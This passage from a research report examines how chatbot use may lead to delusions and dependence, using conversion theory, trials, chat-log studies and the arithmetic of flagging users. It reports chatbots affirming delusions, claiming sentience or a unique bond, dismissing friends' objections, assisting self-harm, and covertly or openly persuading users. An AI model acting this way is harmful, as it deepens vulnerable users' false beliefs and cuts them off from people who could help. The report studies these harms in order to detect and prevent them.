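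Psychosis also tends to develop slowly. In a Yale University study, an average of about 22 months passed between the first changes and a full psychotic episode. In that time a person may become suspicious of coworkers, stop finishing assignments or quarrel with a partner, and then lose the job, the university place or the relationship. A researcher asking about the year before the episode would record that loss as a turning point when it was really an early symptom. The Vanderbilt figures suggest this could be common, because the raters thought the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and brought on new ones in only three.

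### What a case-control study would need

A case-control study starts with people who have an outcome, finds similar people who do not, and compares what happened to each group beforehand. It suits rare outcomes, since researchers would otherwise have to follow a huge number of chatbot users to find a few dozen who were harmed. The table lists what such a study would need to record.

| What to record | Why it matters | Where to find it |
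|---|---|---|
| Dates of moves, job losses, separations and deaths | The event has to come before the heavy use | Employment, housing, court and death records |
| Whether illness could have caused the event | A factory closure or a parent's death is better evidence than a dismissal for odd behavior | Employers, relatives and medical notes |
| Start and amount of chatbot use, and the model version | Use may rise before or after the event, and updates change the product | Chat logs and account data |
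| First signs of illness | They may come months before the diagnosis | Relatives, school records and old messages |
| Sleep and drug use, with dates | Either may be a separate cause or a result of the event | Sleep trackers, prescriptions and drug tests |
| Type of harm | Turning points may predict dependence but not delusions, or the reverse | The same structured interview for every participant |

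The choice of comparison group matters as much as the records. Comparing harmed users with unharmed users of the same age, who used the same chatbot in the same months, would remove much of the confounding by age and product. Matching them on hours of use as well would show whether a turning point adds risk among equally heavy users. But a turning point might cause harm by giving people more time to talk to a chatbot, and matching on hours would hide that effect, so the study would also need a second group of unharmed users not matched on hours. A third group, people with a first episode of psychosis who did not use chatbots, would help to show whether life events matter more when a chatbot is involved.

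The case collections so far are too small to test this prediction. If 20 percent of unharmed users and 43 percent of harmed users had recently reached a turning point, a study would need about 65 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold of statistical significance. If the figures were 20 and 30 percent, it would need almost 300 in each. Vanderbilt found only 28 harmed and 17 unharmed users in more than three years of records, so several hospitals would have to pool their data.

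Psychiatrists at UCSF and Stanford, whose work López González describes, are studying patients' chat logs, partly to learn whether heavy use or illness comes first. With the logs, researchers could date the first strange belief to the minute and rely much less on patients' memories. But the logs would show a divorce only if the user mentioned it, and people who tell a chatbot about their divorce may differ from those who don't. Researchers would still have to ask both groups about their lives or check other records.

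## Check the prediction about weak ties and heavy use

The adapted model also predicts that people harmed by chatbots had fewer people to confide in beforehand than similar unharmed users. Researchers have studied isolation among chatbot users much more than life transitions, and some have run randomized trials. But most of them measured how lonely users felt rather than how many people they could confide in.

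### Three claims about isolated users

The claim that chatbots are dangerous for isolated people could mean that isolated people use them more, that the same use harms isolated people more than others, or that heavy use makes people isolated. Any of these could be true without the others, and each needs a different kind of study.

| Claim | Study that could test it |
|---|---|
| Isolated people use chatbots more | Measure people's ties first, then record their chatbot use over the following months |
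| The same use does isolated people more harm | Randomly assign both isolated and well-connected people to use a chatbot or not, and compare the effect in the two groups |
| Heavy use weakens ties | Randomly assign people to more or less use, and measure their ties before and after |

Researchers can easily confuse them in a single survey. Suppose a survey covers 200 isolated users and 800 others, with 100 heavy users in each group. If 10 percent of heavy users and 1 percent of light users in each group become dependent, then 11 of the 200 isolated users become dependent, as do 17 of the other 800. The isolated users' rate is more than two and a half times as high, even though the same use was no more harmful to them than to the others.

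### Loneliness, network size and someone who would object

In the conversion model, the outside tie that matters is a confidant who knows what the user discusses with the chatbot and would object if it sounded wrong. Neither loneliness nor network size measures whether a user has one. Loneliness is a feeling that people can have even among family, and network size is the number of people someone is in touch with.

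*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) has one of the better measures of close contacts among the large surveys. It covers 1,131 active users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and uses questions adapted from the Lubben Social Network Scale. The original scale counts the relatives and friends a person hears from, could call on for help, and can talk to about private matters. But someone may have four such friends and tell none of them about the chatbot. None of the main trials and surveys appears to have included a question about whether a friend knew about the conversations or would have objected to them, so all the evidence on outside ties is indirect.

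### Do isolated people use chatbots more?

Heavier users probably do have weaker social ties, though the difference may not be large. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of people who used companion chatbots, found that heavier users had smaller social networks. It could not show whether they turned to chatbots because they knew few people or saw people less because they used chatbots. Longer sessions had no significant direct link to loneliness. The researchers named the two groups that scored highest on problematic use "Lonely Moderate Users" and "Fulfilled Dependent Users". If those names are apt, a person can depend on a chatbot without being especially lonely.

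Following people over time gives a better idea of whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), an article on a wellbeing app's website, summarizes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. Lonelier people later turned to chatbots more for company, and people who used chatbots more for company later became lonelier. This suggests that each increases the other, but depression or a bad year could also produce the pattern by making someone both lonelier and more inclined to stay at home with a phone.

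Many people who use chatbots for company aren't obviously isolated. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that 33 percent of a representative sample of 2,028 British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4 percent did so daily. Most of these users used a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, and only 5 percent used a product made for companionship.

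*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, 59 percent of whom were in a romantic relationship. Being single did not predict heavier use a year later, or more use for companionship. Having a partner may not make heavy use less likely, but relationship status is a crude measure of outside ties, just as it was for Lofland and Stark's converts.

### Does heavy use weaken ties?

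*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial, a joint project of MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

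By the end of the study, people who had spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialized less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting scores. The regression coefficients for daily time were 0.03 for loneliness, −0.05 for socializing and 0.10 for dependence, defined as needing the chatbot and feeling distress when away from it.

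The trial was randomized, but participants chose how long to talk, so these results are correlational. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might be lonelier by the fourth and also talk to ChatGPT more. Adjusting for how lonely participants were at the start would not account for the breakup. A life transition could therefore create a link between heavy use and loneliness even if the use did no harm.

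Hardly anyone in the trial used the chatbot heavily, either. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged just under 28. The trial therefore shows little about intensive interaction like Ms. A's.

Phang and colleagues describe the wider project in a companion analysis. The trial used methods from that analysis to estimate time spent and detect emotional content in messages. Later researchers cite the analysis as evidence that social conversation is a small part of what people do with general-purpose chatbots.

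The best evidence that chatbots displace human contact comes from an experiment. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants. They randomly assigned 306 users to stop for two weeks and 319 for one day, and a browser extension blocked 36 AI sites.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. This is a small change, which would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. The two-week group also had more contact with people in person (0.18 standard deviations) and felt better supported (0.10). Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The effects on mood and hours worked were not significant.

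Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84 percent of these participants, and only about 3 percent of the conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. During the two weeks, some asked a relative for a recipe or brainstormed with a colleague when they would normally have asked a chatbot. Chatbots may therefore reduce contact with other people even when users have no emotional bond with the chatbot, by answering questions that people used to ask one another.

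The trial has several weaknesses. People knew which group they were in, and those in the two-week group could earn $80 for complying, compared with $5.71 for the others. About 26 percent of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, as did 14 percent of the two-week group. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably kept out the most dependent users. And a colleague who helps with brainstorming might not question a delusion.

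Zhao and colleagues also found that people who had used AI for longer each day benefited no more from stopping than people who had used it less, which counts against a simple link between hours and harm. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more. Perhaps years of small habits, such as never asking a colleague anything, matter more than daily hours of use. But people who opened accounts early may differ from later users in other ways.

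How people spend their time with a chatbot also seems to matter. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, more intensive use of Character.AI was generally associated with higher well-being, but people who used it for companionship reported lower well-being, particularly if they used it intensively.

Zhang and colleagues followed up their Character.AI users after about a year, and 439 of the 1,182 answered again. The people who had used chatbots most intensively at the start still tended to do so (a standardized coefficient of 0.43). They also used chatbots more for companionship (0.32) and told them more about themselves (0.28). Through this continued use, each standard deviation of extra intensity at the start was linked to slightly lower well-being a year later (about 0.03 standard deviations).

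At follow-up, heavier users also spent less time with other people in person. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as displacement, but they asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether it had fallen or had always been low. Heavy users and people with high well-being were also less likely to answer the second survey.

Given these studies, it is fairly likely that using chatbots slightly reduces contact with other people on average. None of the studies measured whether users lost a close friend who would object to a strange belief, which would be a much bigger change.

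### Does the same use do isolated people more harm?

A September 2026 paper in Nature Human Behaviour by Zhang Qiyang and two colleagues in Singapore argues that it does. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), they think a person with friends can use an AI companion to practice talking to other people, while a person without friends may use it to replace them. This is plausible and fits the conversion model well, but there is little direct evidence for it.

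*The Rise of AI Companions* surveyed Character.AI users and found that people with fewer close contacts had lower well-being. If companionship use were worse for isolated people, this gap should have been wider among those who used the app for companionship, but the survey found no evidence that it was. This is only weak evidence against the argument from Singapore, because the survey measured well-being rather than dependence or false beliefs, and detecting a difference between two effects takes a much larger sample than detecting either effect alone.

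Fang and colleagues assigned conversation topics at random, which allows a more direct comparison. Among people who already socialized little, those who had personal conversations with ChatGPT ended up socializing less than those with a free choice of topic (a coefficient of −0.04), as one would expect if isolated people were more at risk. But among people who were already fairly dependent on the chatbot, personal conversations led to less dependence (−0.08). The team tested many such combinations, and some would reach statistical significance by chance, so neither result should carry much weight until someone replicates it.

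### How a chatbot can relieve loneliness and still create dependence

There is good evidence that companion chatbots make people feel less lonely for a while. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which people felt less lonely after talking to one, and also over a week. Talking to an AI companion helped about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to an AI assistant built for tasks. It seems to have helped mainly because people felt heard. In another study, college students who used a wellness chatbot for six weeks improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students who did not have the app.

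A widower who would otherwise spend the evening watching videos benefits from an hour of feeling heard by a chatbot. It would be a mistake to treat his loneliness as a reason to keep him away from chatbots.

A trial with people who had just reached a turning point had a less favorable result. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes the trial, which Ruo-Ning Li at the University of British Columbia led with nearly 300 students in their first semester. For two weeks, some texted another new student they did not know, some talked daily to a chatbot designed to be warm and supportive, and some wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

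There are two reasons not to conclude that chatbots are useless to newcomers. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* discusses what appears to be the same trial, and notes that the students who texted each other had first met briefly in person and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Still, the other student was also new, lived nearby, and could become a friend, an advantage that no improvement to the chatbot would remove.

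The timing of the measurements explains some of the disagreement. Experiments that measure mood right after a conversation detect relief, which may be gone by the time participants in a two-week trial report how lonely they have been in general. But relief could also contribute to later isolation. People phone friends and accept invitations partly because loneliness is unpleasant, so a person who feels better after an hour with a chatbot has less reason to do either. Over a year they may lose touch with friends, even if they feel content every evening.

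The averages in the MIT and OpenAI trial fit this account. After four weeks, participants were slightly less lonely than at the start and socialized slightly less. However, the trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes.

People can also get less relief from a chatbot over time while wanting that relief more. Kirk and colleagues, at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this in a trial with 2,028 British adults, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was very warm and acted eager for a relationship. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation.

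At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the advantage was 4 points. Over the same weeks, people using every version felt less and less understood by the chatbot but became sadder when conversations ended. The relationship-seeking versions caused about 6 points more of this sadness on average. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" something more while "liking" it less, a pattern researchers know from addiction. They found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health after four weeks.

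Moderately relationship-seeking versions created the most attachment, more than the warmest version did. The typical model released in 2025 was moderately relationship-seeking by the same measure, so ordinary chatbots may create more attachment than a much warmer app.

Sadness at the end of a conversation is much milder than emotional dependence, and most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies. The review concluded that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the evidence does not establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction. To show that relief turns into dependence, researchers would have to follow the same people from the first comforting conversations to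 the point where some try to cut down and fail.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Intensive interaction could affect beliefs as well as friendships, as it seems to have done in the cult Lofland and Stark studied. If time with a chatbot worked the same way, a chatbot that expressed its own opinions should gradually change its users' beliefs.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question,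 while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

This is strong evidence that people do not absorb a chatbot's opinions just by using it for a long time. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly argues that the persuasive power AI shows in experiments has not appeared in the real world. But economic policy rarely comes up in everyday requests, such as help with a spreadsheet or a rash, so someone could have used the covert chatbot every day for eight weeks and heard its argument only a few times. The experiment therefore does not show what effect many hours of argument would have.

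A user who asks a chatbot night after night whether a dead brother left a message is closer to the people in the open conversation, because the belief is the subject of the conversation. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the experimenters chose the topic and the chatbot argued against what people already thought, whereas in AI-reinforced belief the user chooses the topic and the chatbot agrees. People should resist agreement less, though someone who is already convinced also has less room to become more convinced.

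Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. This is less reassuring about harmful attachment than about elections, because people who become attached to a chatbot start the conversations themselves and keep returning to them. Rare cases can also be hard to see in an average. If one user in 1,000 developed a delusion, a group of 3,160 would include about three such users, and the average opinion would hardly change.

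When people do discuss a doubtful belief directly, a chatbot can strengthen it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the chatbot to argue either for or against the theory, and it changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the chatbot as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards. Telling the chatbot to say only accurate things made it much less effective at promoting the theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

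Such changes can last. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o on political opinions remained a month later. Having the same conversation every night might add to the effect each time, or the effect might reach a limit after the first few. None of these experiments repeated the conversation often enough to find out.

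A friend who objects may have trouble keeping up with a chatbot's arguments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, apparently because it supplied more information more quickly. After coaching, the experts could match the AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and human-length messages. But the case of the student who chose his wife over the cult Lofland and Stark studied suggests that a friend doesn't have to win by argument alone.

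Costello and colleagues also found that a later correction could reverse the effect of a conversation that had promoted a conspiracy theory. This gives some support to the idea that outside objections protect people. However, the participants had formed the belief in a single recent conversation, and they had no relationship with the chatbot that they might have feared losing.

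## Look for warning signs in the conversations

A company that runs a chatbot can see a user's conversations, but it can't know about a divorce or a sister who has stopped calling unless the user mentions them. Au Yeung and colleagues note that most cases begin with harmless everyday use, after which the user's beliefs drift gradually as the chatbot affirms them. If that drift shows in the text, a product could in principle detect it before the user's family does.

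### Chat logs from 19 harmed users

Mehta and colleagues' evidence for a feedback loop came from the chat logs of 19 harmed users. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) coded the same logs message by message. Some of the users had answered a public call for volunteers, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organization. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

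Several of the logs begin with ordinary requests. One user asked for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another was writing a screenplay and fell in love with one of its characters. Nine users developed pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of faster-than-light travel. One user died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

The researchers read samples of the logs, listed recurring behaviors, and refined the list to 28 codes. Each code has a definition with examples. The definitions count "I love you" from a chatbot as a claim to be sentient, but not "I understand what you are saying." A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then scored how well each code fit every message, from 0 to 10, using the three previous messages as context. Most codes needed a score of 7 to count, and the most sensitive needed 9.

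| Code | Average share of messages | Users with at least five such messages |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% of the chatbot's | 19 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of the chatbot's | 18 |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of the user's | 18 |
| Chatbot claims a unique connection with the user | 7.7% of the chatbot's | 17 |
| User expresses romantic interest | 5.8% of the user's | 15 |
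| User expresses isolation | 1.6% of the user's | 16 |
| User mentions a mental health diagnosis | 1.4% of the user's | 15 |

To check the coding, three people rated each of 560 messages, and the model's codes matched the majority rating 78 percent of the time. The raters confirmed 13 of the 14 sampled messages that the model had marked as claims of sentience, but only 4 of the 13 it had marked as giving the user's ideas grand significance. The high rate for grand significance (37.5 percent of chatbot messages) is therefore probably an overestimate.

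The figures on isolation are most relevant to the conversion model. Sixteen of the 19 users said at least five times that they felt alone or misunderstood, but they said it so rarely that someone reading a single conversation would probably miss it. Chatbots claimed a special bond more often. One told a user, "Even if no one else listens, I will keep speaking that truth." Another user cited articles and the objections of people they knew as evidence against AI sentience, but the chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for discovering something that others wanted to suppress. Members of the cult that Lofland and Stark studied similarly called a convert's doubts an attack of Satan.

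Moore and colleagues also compared how long conversations continued after different kinds of messages. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same relative point. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was more than 50% longer. But this doesn't show that romance kept people talking. The same pattern would appear if romance simply came up more in long conversations, since 500 messages remain halfway through a 1,000-message conversation and only 10 remain halfway through a 20-message one.

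The order of messages is a little more informative. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim sentience.

Even when users explicitly expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot did not reliably respond safely. Across 69 such messages, it discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 percent and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10 percent.

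The sample has no comparison group. All 19 users came forward because they had been harmed, and the researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. Every user treated the chatbot as a person, but thousands of contented users of companion apps might do the same. Three of the 19 users account for 57 percent of the messages. Moore and colleagues say that their codes describe what happened to these people and can't be used to tell delusional conversations from ordinary ones.

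### How common the signs are in ordinary use

*Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's study of "disempowerment", covers a much broader group of users. It analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales.

One scale, "reality distortion potential", measures whether a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. A conversation is rated severe if Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information. This happened in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 severe ones. In 0.048 percent, the user also appeared to have adopted a false belief, for instance by acting on it. These figures don't give the rate of harm among users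 because they count conversations, and someone who starts 50 a week has many more chances to be counted than someone who starts one.

The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors" that they expected to make harm more likely:

- Attachment is a strong emotional bond. A severe example is "I don't know who I am without you."
- Reliance means needing Claude to get through the day. Some users asked whether to shower or eat first.
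- Authority projection means treating Claude's judgment as superior to one's own.
- Vulnerability covers mental health crises, major life transitions and social isolation. It was severe in about 1 in 300 conversations.

Vulnerability therefore includes both a turning point and weak outside ties. The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often the conversation had a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. This is weak support for the conversion model. The category includes both a recent move and a suicidal crisis, so we can't tell from it whether the move matters. People in trouble also talk more about relationships, and about 8 percent of conversations on that topic had such potential, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development. The same model also rated both vulnerability and risk from the same text, so a dramatic conversation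 could raise both ratings.

Attachment and authority projection were most strongly linked to signs that a user had adopted a false belief or taken an action they regretted. If this holds up, users' comments about the chatbot may be a better warning sign than their comments about their lives.

Even in conversations with moderate or severe reliance, most users seemed to have some human support, though with gaps. About a quarter had no working support. These figures depend on what users chose to mention.

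In conversations that risked distorting a user's view of reality, the risk usually grew as the conversation went on. A user would present a glitch or a coincidence as evidence of surveillance, Claude would reply with something like "CONFIRMED", and the user would add more events to the supposed plot. In a separate sample that users had rated, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Most users who had adopted a false belief still held it when the conversation ended. A company that waits for complaints will therefore miss many of these cases.

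### Does the language grow stronger with continued use?

Anthropic's researchers looked at each conversation separately, so they could not follow a person over weeks. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) measured change within long conversations, but they used simulated users. They gave a language model five old posts by a Reddit user and told it to write in that person's style. The simulated user then exchanged messages with GPT-5 or one of two smaller models for 34 turns.

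Some simulated users imitated people who had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices or feeling unreal. Others imitated people with similar writing habits who posted about subjects like cooking and engineering. A classifier scored each turn from 0 to 1 for "delusion-related language". The first group's scores averaged between 0.72 and 0.75, depending on the chatbot, and rose over the conversation. The second group's scores averaged 0.37 or 0.38 and fell slightly.

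Scores rose most steeply when the subject was whether reality is fake. The chatbots' replies included remarks such as "some philosophers have proposed simulation theories", which is true and would be harmless in most conversations. When the researchers told the chatbot the user's current score before each reply, the scores fell.

Both sides of the conversation in this study were language models, so no person's beliefs changed. The score is also a doubtful measure of delusion. The researchers trained the classifier to tell posts in the two sets of forums apart, and many people who write about feeling unreal know that the feeling is a symptom. A high score may mean only that the conversation stayed on that subject. The study does suggest that a product should compare a user's messages with their earlier ones, since a gradual rise in the score wouldn't be visible in a single message.

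### Four marks of a convert's speech

Researchers of religion have also had difficulty telling who has really converted. In *The Convert as a Social Type*, Snow and Machalek (1983) rejected the usual tests, such as membership and public confessions, which people may make under pressure. They listened to how people talked instead. During his time with the American Buddhists, Snow had noticed that some members reasoned quite differently from others, and he and Machalek identified four signs of conversion in the way people speak.

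Converts reinterpret their life stories. Some Buddhists, for example, recognized problems in their earlier lives only after joining. Converts also explain everything by one cause. One 25-year-old who had moved from job to job used to blame other people, but after converting he blamed only himself. In political movements, converts often shift the other way, from blaming themselves to blaming the system.

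Members refuse comparisons with other groups. When a newcomer said the movement recruited just like Hare Krishna members did in the street, a longtime member insisted that the two weren't the same. Finally, members' mission becomes their identity. A tennis player who had seen no purpose in the game took up chanting and came to feel that tennis was a way of "playing for world peace".

Snow and Machalek argue that the form of such talk identifies a convert, whatever the belief. This could be useful for a chatbot, which can't check whether a user's coworkers are plotting against them but could detect that the user now explains everything by the plot. However, the marks indicate conviction, not harm. One Buddhist's parents found him more pleasant to be around after he joined, although he related nearly everything to karma or chanting. The marks may also appear too late to prevent anything, since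 they describe people who have already converted. Snow and Machalek also don't report how often other people talk this way.

### The marks in an invented chat

Suppose a warehouse manager asks a chatbot to check a staff schedule. Over the next three weeks he comes to believe that his delivery numbers contain a message, and the chatbot several times calls this a profound discovery. The table shows his side of the conversation.

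| What he writes | Mark | Who else might write something similar |
|---|---|---|
| "Can you check next week's schedule for gaps?" | None | Any manager |
| "There's a pattern in these delivery numbers. Am I imagining it?" | None | A careful analyst |
| "I thought I failed college because I was lazy. I was being kept free for this." | Rewritten life story | Someone who has just found a vocation |
| "The power cut, the late truck, my sister's call. It's all the pattern." | One explanation for everything | Someone making a joke |
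| "Don't call it numerology. Nothing like this has ever existed." | Refusal of comparisons | An inventor, who may be right |
| "I'm not a warehouse manager anymore. I'm the one who has to deliver this." | Mission as identity | Someone leaving a job to start a charity |
| "My sister says I need sleep. You are the only one who understands." | None of the four, but a sign of weakening outside ties | A teenager after a family quarrel |

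Each line has an innocent reading, so the sequence matters more than any single line. The best time to help him is probably at the second line, when he still wonders whether he is imagining the pattern, but nothing in that line marks it as a warning sign. The chatbot's praise for his discovery is also a warning sign, and the company can see it without guessing at his state of mind.

This use of the four marks is still untested. Raters could test it by counting the marks in the earlier logs of harmed and unharmed users, without knowing which users were harmed. Even then, some of the marks might come from the chatbot, if users were repeating its phrases.

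### How much depends on the model

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso et al., 2025) tested eight models on the same 16 scripted conversations. Each conversation had 12 user messages, which moved from loneliness or curiosity to a fixed delusion and then to a plan to act on it. Another model scored the replies from 0, for challenging the delusion, to 2, for agreeing with or adding to it. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.26, GPT-5 0.42, GPT-4o 1.08 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.34. The models did worse when the user hid the delusion behind a plausible request. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never suggested getting help from anyone.

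Twelve messages make a short test, since some of the users Moore and colleagues studied talked to a chatbot for months. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) used a slower script of 30 messages, one for each day of a month. The imaginary user is stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and grows suspicious of technology, including the chatbot. The researchers sent the script to 15 models in late 2025, and four trained psychology students rated each reply.

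Claude Haiku 4.5 began treating the messages as possible symptoms on day 3, Claude Opus 4.5 on day 5, GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7, GPT-4o on day 22 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on day 26. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, never did. Every model received the same messages, so these differences came from the models.

Claude Sonnet 4 had the best scores in *The Psychogenic Machine*, but was one of the four models that never identified the problem in the 30-day script. The two tests measured somewhat different things, since a model can decline to confirm a delusion without identifying it as a symptom. Still, Sterna and colleagues place Claude Sonnet 4 among the models that actively engaged with the delusions, so a good result on a short test may not carry over to a month of conversation. They ran the script only once per model, and a second run might have produced different dates.

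Early recognition isn't always better. Claude Haiku 4.5 advised the user to stop talking to it and see a professional on day 3, when his experiences were still mild, and Sterna and colleagues consider this premature. The two GPT-5.1 models eventually recognized the problem, but they never suggested a break from the chatbot and kept presenting themselves as the user's helper. Claude Opus 4.5 comforted the user while advising him on 23 of the 30 days to step away from the chatbot.

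All 15 models are older than the leading models of late 2026, so these tests are better evidence that models differ than of how current models behave. The signs a company should expect to find also depend on the model. For example, most of the claims of sentience in Moore and colleagues' logs probably came from GPT-4o, and such claims could be rarer with a model that avoids them.

### Candidate signs

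These signs come from the logs, the Anthropic study and the research on converts. Nobody has yet shown that any of them separates harmed users from unharmed ones, or how many false alarms each would cause.

About the belief:

- The user stops asking whether an idea is true and starts asking for help to act on it.
- The idea explains more and more unrelated events.
- The user reinterprets their past in its light, rejects every comparison or takes on a mission.
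- The chatbot confirms the idea or tells the user that it has historic or cosmic importance.

About the bond with the chatbot:

- The user treats the chatbot as a conscious partner, and it replies in kind.
- The user asks it to make ordinary decisions, or says that it knows better than they do.
- The user is distressed about losing a conversation, or invents rituals and files to preserve the chatbot's personality.

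About other people:

- The user says, "You are the only one who understands."
- The user dismisses friends, family or a therapist as unable to help, or hides the conversations from them.
- The user reports someone's objection, and the chatbot explains it away.
- The chatbot claims to understand or support the user as nobody else does.

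## Decide which signals justify a response

Because unharmed users outnumber harmed ones by hundreds to one, nearly everyone who shows a warning sign can be unharmed, even if the sign is far more common among harmed users. Before acting on a sign, a company needs to know how many people it would flag by mistake and how the mistake would affect them.

### The arithmetic for one million users

Suppose a chatbot has one million weekly users. The calculation needs five numbers, and only the base rate comes from data about chatbot users.

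- **Base rate** (an estimate): 0.15 percent of users, or 1,500 people, have the outcome. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives this as the share of weekly users who show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.
- **Life transitions among harmed users** (an assumption): 72 percent have recently had one. This is the figure for Snow and Phillips' American Buddhists, since nobody has measured it for chatbot users.
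- **Life transitions among unharmed users** (a guess): 40 percent.
- **A sign in the conversation, among harmed users** (a guess): 80 percent show it. The sign might be telling the chatbot that it is the only one who understands.
- **The same sign among unharmed users** (a guess): 1 percent show it.

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged users who really have the outcome.

| Signal | Harmed users flagged | Unharmed users flagged | Positive predictive value |
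|---|---|---|---|
| Recent life transition | 1,080 | 399,400 | 0.27% |
| Sign in the conversation | 1,200 | 9,985 | 10.7% |
| Both, if independent | 864 | 3,994 | 17.8% |

On these assumptions, 0.27 percent of people with a recent life transition are harmed, nearly four times the 0.07 percent rate among people without one. But a company that flagged everyone with a recent transition would flag about 370 unharmed people for every harmed one.

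Better research on life transitions could do little to change this. Even if every harmed user had been through one, the positive predictive value would be only 0.37 percent, because so many unharmed users have been through one too.

The conversation sign does better because its likelihood ratio is much higher. This ratio is how many times more common a signal is among harmed users than among unharmed ones. It is 72/40, or 1.8, for life transitions and 80/1, or 80, for the conversation sign. Among all users, there is 1 harmed user for every 666 unharmed ones. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds among users who show the signal, which are about 1 to 8 for the conversation sign.

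A company therefore gains more by reducing false alarms than by catching more cases. Flagging all 1,500 harmed users instead of 1,200 would raise the conversation sign's positive predictive value from 10.7 to 13.1 percent, while flagging half as many unharmed users would raise it to 19.4 percent.

Requiring both signals misses 336 of the harmed users whom the conversation sign alone would find. The apparent improvement also depends on the two signals being independent among unharmed users, meaning that those with a recent transition are no more likely than the rest to show the conversation sign. That is doubtful, since someone who has just divorced has more reason than most to tell a chatbot that nobody else understands. If 80 percent of the users wrongly flagged by the conversation sign had been through a transition, instead of 40 percent, requiring both would leave 7,988 false alarms and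 a positive predictive value of 9.8 percent, lower than for the conversation sign alone.

### What changes if the assumptions are wrong

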